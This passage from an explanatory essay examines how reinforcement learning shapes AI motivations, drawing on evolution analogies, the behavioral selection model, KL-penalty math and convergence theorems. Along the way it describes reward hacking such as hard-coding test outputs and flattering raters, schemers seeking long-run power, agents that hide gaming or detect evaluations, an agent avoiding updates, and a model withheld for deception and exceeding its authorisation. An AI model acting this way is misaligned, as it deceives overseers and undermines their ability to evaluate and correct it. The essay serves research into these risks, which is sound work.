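In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala objects to how evolution is compared with AI training. He argues that evolution selected particular adaptations in particular environments, not fitness itself, and that fitness measures how strongly it selected them. Sotala is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who argued that human behaviour diverged from reproductive fitness when technologies such as contraception arrived.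 Sotala replies that if one looks at the adaptations themselves, people today pursue much the same goals as their ancestors. He concludes that if the analogy holds at all, AI systems should be much more likely to just do what training selected them to do.

The idea carries over to policy gradients, where reward multiplies the update and the agent's own actions determine what there is to strengthen. It suggests forecasting the coding agent's behaviour from a record of what it did to earn reward, without asking what the reward function was "for". This is a good discipline, but the same record may fit both "writes programs that work" and "writes programs that pass the tests", among other things that went along with reward, and these imply different behaviour in new situations. Also, a forecast that the agent will keep doing the same thing is reassuring only if the same thing still has good results.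 Human drives, for example, can stay the same but stop leading to children once contraception is available.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human case is too different from AI training to support conclusions about it. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outrun the methods that keep it safe.) Genes set up a brain, which then learns for a lifetime. Pope estimates that at two updates a second, a brain goes through about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small adjustment to the genes. The signals that train the brain don't refer to genetic fitness, and evolution doesn't correct a brain that learns something unhelpful, so a mismatch between human values and fitness is easy to predict. AI developers, by contrast, normally apply reward directly to the network they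 are going to use.

Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and deployed them in another. A modern brain learns from scratch in modern surroundings. Comparing it with an ancestral brain means comparing two separate training runs, so the comparison can't show how one trained system will behave when its situation changes.

If Pope is right, evolution can still refute the general rule, but it is very weak evidence of how often the rule fails in reinforcement learning. His argument also removes one reason to doubt Christiano, because a signal that acts on every update has far more chances to shape a network's goals than fitness had to shape a brain's. Pope considers learning within a human lifetime more informative than evolution, though he adds that this is a very low bar. Turner also draws on human learning, noting that people learn partly from rewards in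 the brain but mostly don't live for those rewards. Christiano replied that human brains don't appear to be pure reinforcement learners, so we can learn little about agents trained on reward from the fact that people don't pursue it.

### Populations and single networks

Philosophers of biology have also long disputed what selection can explain. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober argued that it explains a population's make-up but never an individual's traits. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* illustrates the claim with a woman who picks partners for their blue eyes. Her preference helps explain why all her partners have been blue-eyed, but not why one of them, Thom, has blue eyes rather than brown, since he would have had them whether or not she picked him. *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain* (2022) states Sober's thesis more exactly, as the claim that selection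 can't explain why an organism has its actual traits as opposed to *the very same organism* having different ones.

Karen Neander replied, in papers from 1988 and 1995, that selection does more than sort what already exists. Complex traits arise in many steps. When selection spreads an early step through a population, the next step can occur in more organisms, so selection helps explain why the complex trait ever appeared. Defenders of Sober's position can accept this about how a type of trait originates and still deny that selection explains why a particular organism has the trait.

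They argue by asking what would have happened if selection had favoured a different trait. This organism's parent would have either left no offspring or had offspring with the same traits as before, so this organism wouldn't have had the different trait in either case. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, argues that this test is too strict. Suppose a traveller is stuck in London because there are leaves on the line there and the drivers in Paris are on strike. Removing either obstacle alone wouldn't get the traveller to Paris, but both belong in the explanation. Birch prefers to take the most plausible story in which the outcome is different and ask what would have to change. For a particular bat to have feathers instead of fur, both the mutations and the selection pressures on its ancestors would have to change, because the intermediate forms would otherwise have died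 out. So selection helps explain the bat's fur.

In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions, but that Sober's claim, even when correctly understood, does not hold universally. One of Cheng's counterexamples is horizontal gene transfer, in which an organism acquires genes from an organism that isn't its parent.

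That is probably the closest biological parallel to a training update, because the same individual continues with altered instructions. Sober's argument has little force against explanations of this kind. If the script had rewarded short programs, the same network, with the same initial parameters, would have learned to write shorter ones. Reward can therefore explain why this network has this habit. Best-of-n sampling is more like the case of Thom. When a scorer picks one passing program out of 16, the scorer explains why the submitted program passes, but that program would have passed anyway. Ringer's dogs have the same limitation as an analogy, since breeding and killing never change an individual dog. A comment on *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* warns against treating gradient descent as just picking a low-loss model from all possible models, because this ignores the sequence of small changes.

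Neander's point about cumulative steps applies to reinforcement learning. Suppose a program needs two tricks, and each appears independently in 1% of the agent's attempts. Both appear together once in 10,000 attempts. If the first trick earns some reward by itself, and updates raise its frequency to 50%, the combination appears once in 200. Reward then helps explain why the agent ever wrote such a program, as well as why it kept doing so. If only complete solutions earn reward, the first trick isn't reinforced on its own, and reward no longer helps explain how the agent first came to write the program. An elaborate strategy for getting reward would likewise need its early steps to earn some reward.

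Evolution is a less reliable guide to how fast rare strategies spread. If the coding agent's original mix of programs were a population in which each program left copies in proportion to its reward, the unfinished programs would vanish after one generation. Honest attempts would outnumber hard-coding by 5 to 1 at first, but the ratio would fall by a fifth every generation, and hard-coding would be ahead after eight generations. Under the exact policy gradient in the first section, the ratio initially rises, so in this simple case hard-coding loses ground at first, when reasoning from evolution would predict a gain.

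### Agents that already know about reward

Turner's original argument relied on the agent not knowing about reward early in training, which is when he thought reward-seeking would probably have to take hold to become its main goal. By the time the agent learned about reward, updates would have given it other goals, and those would give it reasons to avoid the button. He had in mind an agent like the robot, and he said at the time that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model.

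In 2025 Turner withdrew this part of the argument. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. Some of its first responses may already contain thoughts about what will score well, and an update can strengthen those thoughts like any others. Turner now says that training on human feedback may well do this. He also suggests that a model might learn from its training text that clever AI systems always try to get reward, conclude that it is one of them, and act accordingly.

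In his earlier argument, he treated the starting probability of reward-directed thinking as practically zero. Under the update rule, a probability of zero makes the update zero, however large the advantage. Pretraining makes the probability positive, so the update can be nonzero. How far such thinking grows still depends on whether the thoughts influence what the agent does and whether the resulting actions get more reward than the alternatives. On coding problems with sound tests, those actions don't get more reward.

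Two of Turner's claims don't depend on what the agent knows. The first is that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the agent's goal, and the second is that a reward function in realistic settings doesn't state what its designers value. His claim that trained systems won't put reward first has become more of an open empirical question, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't lead them to do so spontaneously. The correction also weakens his argument about the button, which depends on other goals forming before the agent understands reward. A language model starts with the concept of reward, familiarity with the tasks, and often some training in being helpful. The one that reinforcement learning strengthens most will depend on how often each guides the model's early responses and how much reward those responses earn.

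## The view that selection and starting tendencies decide together

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argue for weighing selection and starting tendencies together. They point out that people with very different forecasts rely on the same argument. Some expect agents that seek reward, some expect agents with a bundle of learned habits, and others expect agents with a hidden long-term goal, but all of them argue that the agent they expect would behave in ways that training rewards.

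### From actions to influence in deployment

Mallen and Shlegeris start from Turner's cognitive patterns. A pattern's influence is how much the agent's actions depend on it, so a pattern that substantially changes action probabilities in many contexts has a lot of influence. Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions the agent expects to bring about a certain result. The result can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening bracket. They use motivations to predict what the agent will do, without claiming that the network has a separate part for each one.

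Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The consequences of its actions form a causal graph, which in simplified form is a chain:

program → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term effects

To estimate how strongly training selects a pattern, you work out what the pattern would make the agent do in training. You then trace the causal chain from those actions to see how much they add to the pattern's own influence in deployment. If the agent is competent, you can often skip the individual actions and just ask where its goal falls in that chain. For example, a competent agent that wants reward will find ways to get it, and the updates will then strengthen the pattern that made it seek reward.

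An agent can aim for a result that has no effect on training. Suppose the training system also writes each reward to a log file, and the agent aims for a high number in the log. If it can raise the number only by passing the tests, training selects for this motivation. If it can edit the log directly, it can raise the number without affecting the updates, and training doesn't select for the motivation. So the fitness of a motivation can depend on what the agent is able to do.

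The training algorithm can also make influence differ from reward. Many set-ups limit how far one good result can move the policy. Suppose the limit applies at an advantage of 1. A program that always has an advantage of 1 then strengthens its pattern twice as much, on average, as a gamble with an even chance of 3 or 0, because the 3 is counted as 1. Yet the gamble earns more reward on average. Mallen cites such limits as a reason why the fittest agent may not be exactly the one that maximises reward.

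### Motivations that training can't tell apart

A motivation is maximally fit if no other motivation would gain more influence through the behaviour it causes. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds:

- *Fitness-seekers* want selection itself or something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that follows from selection. An agent that wants power in the long run, for example, has a reason to score well now so that the company will deploy it.
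- Mixtures of narrow drives, which they call "optimal kludges", consist of many smaller aims that together produce the best-scoring behaviour. Such an agent might hard-code outputs when it sees a certain type of test and flatter the user when someone will rate the answer, without having any general interest in its score.

Christiano and Cotra mostly had agents of the first two kinds in mind, while Turner's account of learned habits is closer to the third.

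The motivation that developers intend is usually missing from this list because the reward is flawed. With the faulty tests described earlier, an agent that tried to write correct programs passed 76% of the time, and one that guessed what the tests would accept passed 80%. Suppose the reward model is also flawed and gives an average of 0.70 to a frank description of the program but 0.75 to an overconfident one. An agent with the intended motivation then earns a total of 1.46 per problem, and an agent that exploits both flaws earns 1.55.

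The table adds a test that Mallen discusses, in which developers honestly offer the agent a perfect score for doing something that will lead them to withdraw it from use.

| Motivation | What the agent wants | Average reward in training | Likely response to the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | A working program, frankly described | 1.46 | Declines |
| Fitness-seeking (for reward) | A high score on this task | 1.55 | Accepts |
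| Scheming | Power in the long run | 1.55 | Declines |
| Narrow drives | Output that fits the tests, and a confident tone | 1.55 | Depends on how closely the offer resembles its training tasks |

The last three agents could write identical programs throughout training, so their rewards couldn't be used to tell them apart. If the developers repaired the tests and the reward model, the intended agent could earn as much as the others. It would then be maximally fit too, but the repair alone wouldn't make training favour it over the others.

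Reward-seeking is one type of fitness-seeking. An agent might instead want deployment for its own sake, and give up reward when a high score would put deployment at risk. Like a schemer, this agent would decline the offer. Mallen argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take this goal seriously, because it too is simple and works across many tasks. The agent differs from a schemer mainly in how far ahead it looks. A schemer may want influence over decades, while this agent wants to get through the current round of selection or stay in use.

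### Implicit priors and Bayesian updating

The *implicit prior* is everything other than reward that makes one outcome of training more likely than another. It includes the starting policy and perhaps a tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. Mallen and Shlegeris took the term from Bayesian updating, in which you begin with a probability for each hypothesis, multiply it by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior distribution. Here each possible motivation is a hypothesis, and its fitness corresponds to how well the hypothesis fits the evidence. A forecaster should then expect the motivation that training produces to be something like a random draw from the posterior. The fittest motivation may well be less likely than a slightly less fit one that was far more common at the start.

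For individual responses, the comparison is exact when training includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under this penalty has the form of a posterior, with the starting policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, where $r$ is the reward. Maximising reward minus the penalty is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the trained policy to that posterior.

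For hard-coding (h) and honest attempts (o), the formula becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(o)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(h)}{\pi_0(o)} + \frac{r_h - r_o}{\beta}$$

The agent in the first section starts with five honest attempts for every hard-coded program, and hard-coding earns 0.2 more reward. The two are equally common in the best policy when the penalty $\beta$ is about 0.12, and hard-coding is more common only when $\beta$ is smaller than that. If hard-coding starts out a thousand times rarer than honest attempts, it needs a reward advantage of about $6.9\beta$ to become as common. At $\beta = 0.25$ that is 1.7, which is impossible when rewards run from 0 to 1.

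The formula supports the view that both components matter, but only under certain conditions. It describes the best policy under the penalty, and a real run may stop before reaching it. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on whatever earns the most reward, and the starting policy matters only when there are ties for the highest reward. In runs without the penalty, which are common for reasoning models, any further effect of the starting policy must come from the path training takes.

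The formula applies to responses, whereas Mallen and Shlegeris want to forecast motivations. If several motivations lead to the same responses, the reward term between them is zero, so by analogy training should leave their relative proportions unchanged. The choice among fitness-seekers, schemers and narrow drives then depends entirely on the prior. Mallen has suggested one reason that fitness-seekers might be more likely than schemers. A schemer needs the extra thought that it should score well only as long as this serves its larger goal. Training never requires the agent to use that condition, so the condition might fade and leave a fitness-seeker. This is a conjecture about how networks learn, and selection on behaviour does not directly support it.

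### Selection by developers

Companies also test trained models, reject some and retrain others, so an agent's actions can affect its influence in deployment this way too. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it also showed more deception than its predecessor.

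The rejection kept one trained policy from reaching the public, but it didn't remove the underlying network's tendencies. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, look for what caused the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Truthful reporting becomes the fitter behaviour if the new reward catches all false reports, but more careful deception gains an advantage if it catches only the crude ones.

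Testing therefore changes which motivations are fit. An agent that wants only a high score on the current task has no reason to hide its specification gaming from a later inspection, but schemers and agents that want to be deployed do. Agents with the intended motivation also benefit if the tests catch gaming that the training reward missed.

Suppose a company has many candidate agents, of which 60% have the intended motivation, 30% game their tasks openly and 10% game them only when they expect to get away with it. In each round of testing, 90% of the intended agents, 20% of the open gamers and 95% of the concealers pass. (The intended agents fail slightly more often than the concealers because they make innocent mistakes and don't hide them.) If the rounds are independent, the intended agents make up 78% of the survivors after one round and 83% after three, while the concealers' share rises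 from 10% at the start to 16% after three rounds. Almost no open gamers are left by then, so further testing mostly removes intended agents. After ten rounds, 78% of the survivors are intended agents and 22% are concealers.

The essay *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* considers the hypothesis that aligned systems generally drift into misalignment after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for apparent alignment using fixed, unreliable measures. It compares selection pressure to the gas that keeps a pot warm, because both may run out. In the example above, the useful pressure runs out when the open gamers are gone, though a new test that recognises concealers would restore it. A test also can't help much if good candidates are scarce. If only 1% of candidates have the intended motivation, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, about 2% of those that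 pass will have it.

This kind of selection can produce concealment even in an agent that has no plan to conceal anything. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) compares it to the ways prey animals avoid predators, which work even if the animal doesn't know it is hiding. An agent that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation can score better than one that behaves the same everywhere, so selection can favour the ability to detect evaluations. The paper presents the comparison as an analogy and leaves the mechanism in actual models to future work.

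In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models that each carry a set of beliefs. Each belief has a true value to the world and a score on an alignment test. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it is harmful but scores well. Models with better scores leave more copies. When score and value were unrelated, deceptive beliefs made up 35% of the final population, compared with the 25% expected by chance at the start. When score and value matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs survived. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner, but the deceptive share it settled at stayed between 19% and 21% at every strength. The copies in these runs were exact, so selection could only act on beliefs that were already there.

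In a version with three clusters of beliefs, 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, and 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. This probably exaggerates the increase, because beliefs from the neutral cluster can also be slightly harmful and score well, and these count as deceptive at the end. When Eicher let beliefs mutate, deception fell significantly without a loss of test scores only if the evaluators improved and the tests changed over time. Beliefs in this simulation can't plan, and nothing in it corresponds to a gradient update, so it shows how fixed tests can fail but not how often they do for real models.

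### What the selection model leaves out

Mallen and Shlegeris admit that their model leaves out path dependence, the effect of the order and chance content of earlier updates. Two runs with the same reward and starting policy can diverge because a hard-coded program happened to appear in the first useful batch of only one of them. If an early habit of hard-coding shapes what the agent tries later, the difference can last. The causal graph compares motivations by the influence they would gain, but it doesn't show whether a run ever gets from one to another.

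In May 2026, Mallen made a larger concession in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. He still considers the model quite predictive, especially in the short to medium term, but he wrote that he should have put more emphasis on reflection. An agent can reason about what it wants and change its aims without any update to its parameters. For example, an agent that has always worked for a high score may be deployed where there is no score, and it is hard to predict what it will then decide it wants. Mallen thinks reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations.

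He also expects motivations to spread between running copies of a model, much as ideas spread between people. Much of what people want comes from their culture and isn't explained by selection among their distant ancestors. Copies of a model could influence one another through messages, shared notes and long-term memory. One of his examples is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had a message board that could serve as such a channel, although that doesn't show motivations spread through it. Mallen notes that current models tend to become incoherent over very long tasks, which limits this process for now.

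If he is right about reflection and transmission, a forecast based on selection applies best to the agent as it leaves training. The longer the agent works, remembers and communicates, the less developers will learn about its motivations from the forecast.

### Could the model turn out to be wrong?

One worry is that this view can be made to fit any result. Someone can credit selection when training produces a reward-seeker, and say the prior must have favoured instruction-following when it produces an agent that gives up reward to follow its instructions. The view has no predictive value unless someone can specify the prior before seeing the result.

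People who reason from selection reach opposite conclusions. Cotra expected pressure for high ratings to produce an agent that would eventually seize control. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that developers select AI systems for being useful, which makes them submissive and sycophantic, and that nothing in this selection or in the learning algorithms would create a desire to dominate. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, the difference lies mostly in the prior. A sycophant and a schemer can both please the rater, so selection for high ratings doesn't determine which one training produces. The 2026 paper's argument does make it less likely that training rewards domination directly, as natural selection sometimes did. But it doesn't rule out a schemer, whose desire for power needs no direct reward if it leads to well-rated behaviour.

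The objection is weaker when researchers measure the prior in advance, which they can do for visible behaviour by sampling from the starting policy. They could then train copies of that policy with different KL penalties and plot the logarithm of the ratio of hard-coded to honest programs against 1/β. In the toy example, the formula predicts a straight line with a slope of 0.2, the difference in reward. A different starting policy would only move the line up or down. If the points didn't fit, the posterior formula would be a poor description of that training, though someone could still argue that the runs had stopped too early. Researchers can also hold the reward fixed and change the starting policy, and the selection model predicts that the outcome may then change.

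Forecasts about motivations are much harder to test, because researchers can't sample programs to count the motivations that produce the same behaviour. They have to look at situations where the motivations would lead to different actions, such as when an agent is offered a perfect score in return for withdrawing. Mallen expects developers to notice reward-seekers at first, partly through tests like this. But an agent that declines might have the intended motivation, be a schemer, or be a reward-seeker that doesn't believe the offer.

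Mallen also thinks that if developers keep selecting against visible gaming while racing to deploy useful systems, they risk ending up with misalignment that is harder to detect and remove. If successive models gamed less and less on tests that the developers had never used for training or for deciding what to release, that would be evidence against his forecast.

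## Whether training reaches the reward-optimal policy

Christiano conceded that gradient descent won't find optimal policies, but many people still begin forecasting what training will produce by asking which policy would score best. Proofs that certain reinforcement-learning algorithms reach a reward-optimal policy give this approach some support. Practical training violates several of the assumptions in those proofs, and some violations matter much more than others.

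### What the convergence theorems prove

The textbook example is value iteration, which isn't a policy gradient. It keeps a table with an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward the agent can still collect from each state $s$, and repeatedly replaces every entry by

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. News of a distant reward travels back through the table one step per sweep. Each sweep also shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ less than 1% of it remains after 44 sweeps. An agent that then picks the best-looking action in every state comes as close to optimal as one likes. The procedure needs an entry for every state and full knowledge of what every action does, including actions that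 nobody has tried.

Turner thinks such theorems have misled people about real agents. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, value iteration would eventually send the agent there to take it. But a real agent doesn't try every action, and one that did would soon destroy itself, so he concludes that the theorems don't apply even in spirit. That seems right for a robot operating in the world, but it is less convincing for the coding agent, which can write thousands of bad programs in a sandbox without harming itself.

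*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the main convergence result for policy gradients. It concerns a softmax policy with a separate logit for each action in each state, trained on the exact gradient. If the step size is small enough and every state has some chance of being the starting state, the policy's value converges to the optimum from every state and never falls during training. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. The paper leaves open whether convergence still holds when some states are never starting points.

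The reason for the condition on starting states is visible in the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)$$

Here $d(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. If the agent rarely reaches a state, the gradient there is tiny no matter how good an action is. A very small gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it never gets near the reward. The same paper gives the example of a long chain of states where only one of four actions leads forward and the only reward is at the far end. If the agent picks the forward action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, even though the policy is very poor. Algorithms designed to explore can solve the same chain in a reasonable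 number of tries, so the difficulty comes from following the gradient.

### How long convergence can take

Mei and colleagues later proved that the remaining gap shrinks at least in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. This sounds fast, but the constant in front depends on the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed how bad that can get. They built a task with at most three actions per state and gave the algorithm every advantage: exact gradients, equal starting probabilities for all actions, and equal chances of starting in any state. It still needs at least

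$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

The difficulty comes from a chain of key states that depend on one another. Each state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed to learn the state two places before it. Leaving constants aside, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places later takes about 32,000, and continuing to count every second state, the next two take 5.6 million and 13 billion. An action can look bad until the agent has learned what to do afterwards, and by then its probability may be so low that it takes a very long time to recover. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the same intuition, that the method is slow when the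 best action's probability is close to zero.

Li and colleagues designed their task to be hard, so it doesn't show that ordinary tasks take this long. The task also requires a long sequence of decisions. A language model that gives one response and gets one reward doesn't make such a sequence, at least if the whole response counts as a single action. An agent that works on a project for hours has a task more like theirs.

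### When the best action starts out rare

Training can be slow even with one decision and three actions. Take the coding agent again, with rewards of 0 for failing, 0.8 for a faithful attempt and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the tests, but suppose it starts out much weaker, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The average reward is then

$$0.09 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.082$$

In one step, the faithful action's logit rises by $0.09 \times (0.8 - 0.082) = 0.0646$ and the exploit's by $0.01 \times (1 - 0.082) = 0.0092$, each multiplied by the learning rate. As in the first section's example, the successful action with the lower reward gains faster, here by a factor of about seven.

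Once the agent no longer fails, training starts to favour the exploit over the faithful action. When the probabilities are 0 for failing, 0.99 for the faithful action and 0.01 for the exploit, the average reward is 0.802. The exploit's logit then rises by $0.01 \times 0.198 = 0.00198$ times the learning rate, and the faithful action's falls by the same amount. If $x$ is the exploit's probability, the gap between the two logits closes at a rate of $0.4\,x(1-x)$ times the learning rate.

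With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, the whole run looks roughly like this:

| Step | Fails | Faithful attempt | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 39% | 59% | 2% |
| 300 | 4% | 95% | 0.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.3% |

The exploit's probability rises at first because failures are disappearing, then falls as faithful attempts become more common. It is still only about 1% at step 15,000, but it draws level with faithful attempts at roughly step 18,000 and then the exploit replaces them. Exact training therefore ends at the reward-optimal policy, which is the exploit, as the theorem requires. But that policy does not describe the agent's behaviour for most of the run. An agent stopped anywhere between steps 300 and 15,000 would nearly always do the task faithfully.

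The delay depends heavily on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, changes each logit in proportion to the advantage, without multiplying by the action's probability. In the example, the exploit gains on faithful attempts from the first step and, with the same learning rate, catches up after about 110 steps. Li and colleagues note that with exact gradients, the number of steps this method needs doesn't grow with the number of states, and they describe PPO as built on it. Lambert describes PPO as closer to the ordinary gradient. The 18,000 steps therefore don't predict how long the delay would be in a real PPO run.

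### What sampling changes

Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which can change where training ends as well as how long it takes. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied the baseline, the number that the algorithm subtracts from each reward before updating. The advantage uses the policy's average reward as the baseline, but others are possible. The choice does not change the average update, so people had mostly chosen baselines to reduce noise.

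Chung and colleagues used natural policy gradient to train policies to choose between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting probabilities were about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, so the best action was again the rarest. With the baseline that minimises noise, some of their 15 runs settled permanently on the action worth 0.7. When they raised that baseline by 0.5, every run reached the best action. Lowering it by 0.5 produces exactly as much noise as raising it by 0.5, but some runs again got stuck.

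With a low baseline, almost any reward makes the action that earned it more likely. The agent then repeats that action and may never try the best one again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended on the action worth 0, and larger step sizes made this more common. A high baseline makes the agent less likely to repeat what it has just done, which slows learning but makes it harder to get stuck. Chung and colleagues also proved that the algorithm converges if it is guaranteed to keep sampling every action often enough.

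This is a counterexample to the idea that training always finds the best policy eventually, but it may not describe how language models are usually trained. When Chung and colleagues used the average reward as the baseline, all their runs reached the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that sampled natural policy gradient converges to the optimum with this baseline because it makes the updates less aggressive, even though the noise can still be unlimited. GRPO's baseline estimates that average from a small group of responses, so it resembles the safer choice, although the estimate can be far off in any one group.

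A single group can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose the coding agent in the example writes eight programs, of which seven fail and one exploits the flaw, as happens in about 4% of groups. The group's average reward is 0.125, and the exploit's logit rises by 0.109 times the learning rate, about 12 times as much as under the exact gradient. The faithful action gets no credit because the agent didn't try it.

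Geodesic simulated updates of this kind for its faithful and exploiting actions. With small groups and large steps, runs from the same starting policy diverged widely, and their direction depended largely on which actions were sampled in the first few steps. For some starting policies, the agent was still faithful when training with the exact gradient stopped, but in a few sampled runs it found the exploit early and learned it. Stopping early is therefore much less dependable protection than the exact calculation suggests. The simulations involve a single task, and Geodesic leaves open whether training on many tasks would behave the same way.

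### The raspberry and the blueberry

In all these examples, the agent doesn't choose what it samples. Turner, in his exchange with Christiano, imagined an agent that does. It has earned a reward of 1 for getting raspberries, and its updates have made it want them. Now it faces a maze that also contains a blueberry with a reward of 100. The agent foresees that getting the blueberry would update it to seek blueberries in future, so that it would end up with fewer raspberries. It therefore avoids that part of the maze. No update ever pushes it towards blueberries, and its policy can stay far from reward-optimal indefinitely.

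The convergence theorems' assumptions exclude this agent. A softmax with finite logits gives every action some probability, and the exact gradient accounts for the blueberry however rarely the agent goes there. When the gradient is estimated from samples, though, a probability of one in a billion is effectively zero.

One commenter replied that the example combines abilities in a strange way. To foresee the update, the agent needs a model of what will happen when it gets the blueberry, and that model would also predict the reward of 100. A sensible agent that plans with a model would then get the blueberry. He offered to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would do so. Another commenter answered that a learned estimate of how good situations are steers such agents, and this estimate can differ from the actual reward. The first pointed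 out that EfficientZero has a learned estimate too, and that it could hardly learn at all if it avoided every new source of reward.

The reply is convincing for EfficientZero, because its designers built it to choose plans with high predicted reward. But an agent can predict a reward without pursuing it, as Turner's robot does with its button. A policy-gradient network has no built-in planner that searches for reward, so whether it would act on a prediction of 100 depends on what its earlier updates strengthened. Turner's example shows that a capable agent could deliberately avoid the reward-optimal policy. A language model could in principle do something similar by never producing the behaviour that an update would strengthen. But the example gives no evidence that training produces agents with both the foresight and the settled preference for raspberries that the robot has.

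### What language models can find

For language models, much of the dispute is about whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions or just makes the model more reliable at producing those it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. At $k = 1$ this is the ordinary success rate, which training rewards, while a $k$ in the hundreds gives a rough idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

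Yue et al. (2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt. When the models had $k$ attempts at each problem and needed only one to be correct, the starting models caught up with and overtook the trained ones as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$. On a set of competition problems, the starting model could also solve nearly all of those that the trained model solved.

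With 128 attempts at a maths problem, a model could reach the correct answer by a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. The programming results were similar, and a wrong program has almost no chance of passing every test by luck. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's randomness to match the starting model's. It still fell short at large $k$, so reduced randomness alone does not explain the gap.

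Training can raise a model's success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, is 96%. If training brings one problem to 90% and the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@64 falls to 50%. Training rewards single attempts, so this change greatly increases the expected reward. A loss of variety therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has failed.

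They also trained one model with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and compared each trained version's success rate with the starting model's pass@256. On held-out problems like those in training, the gap was about 43 percentage points for every algorithm. On the training problems themselves, the success rate in one run rose only from 26.1% to 42.5%. These policies were well short of reward-optimal, even though the starting model could already sample correct answers to many of the problems they failed. Lucky guesses inflate the gap somewhat but are unlikely to account for most of it.

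Later work mostly finds the same pattern. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), earlier counts on two mathematics benchmarks found that only 0 to 1% of problems were solved by the trained model but not by the base model, with up to 1,024 attempts each. The paper cites two explanations. The small groups of attempts that the algorithm samples often miss the rare successes on hard problems, and the updates favour answers the model was already likely to give. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That is one run, and on a test of 30 problems the fall would amount to a single problem.

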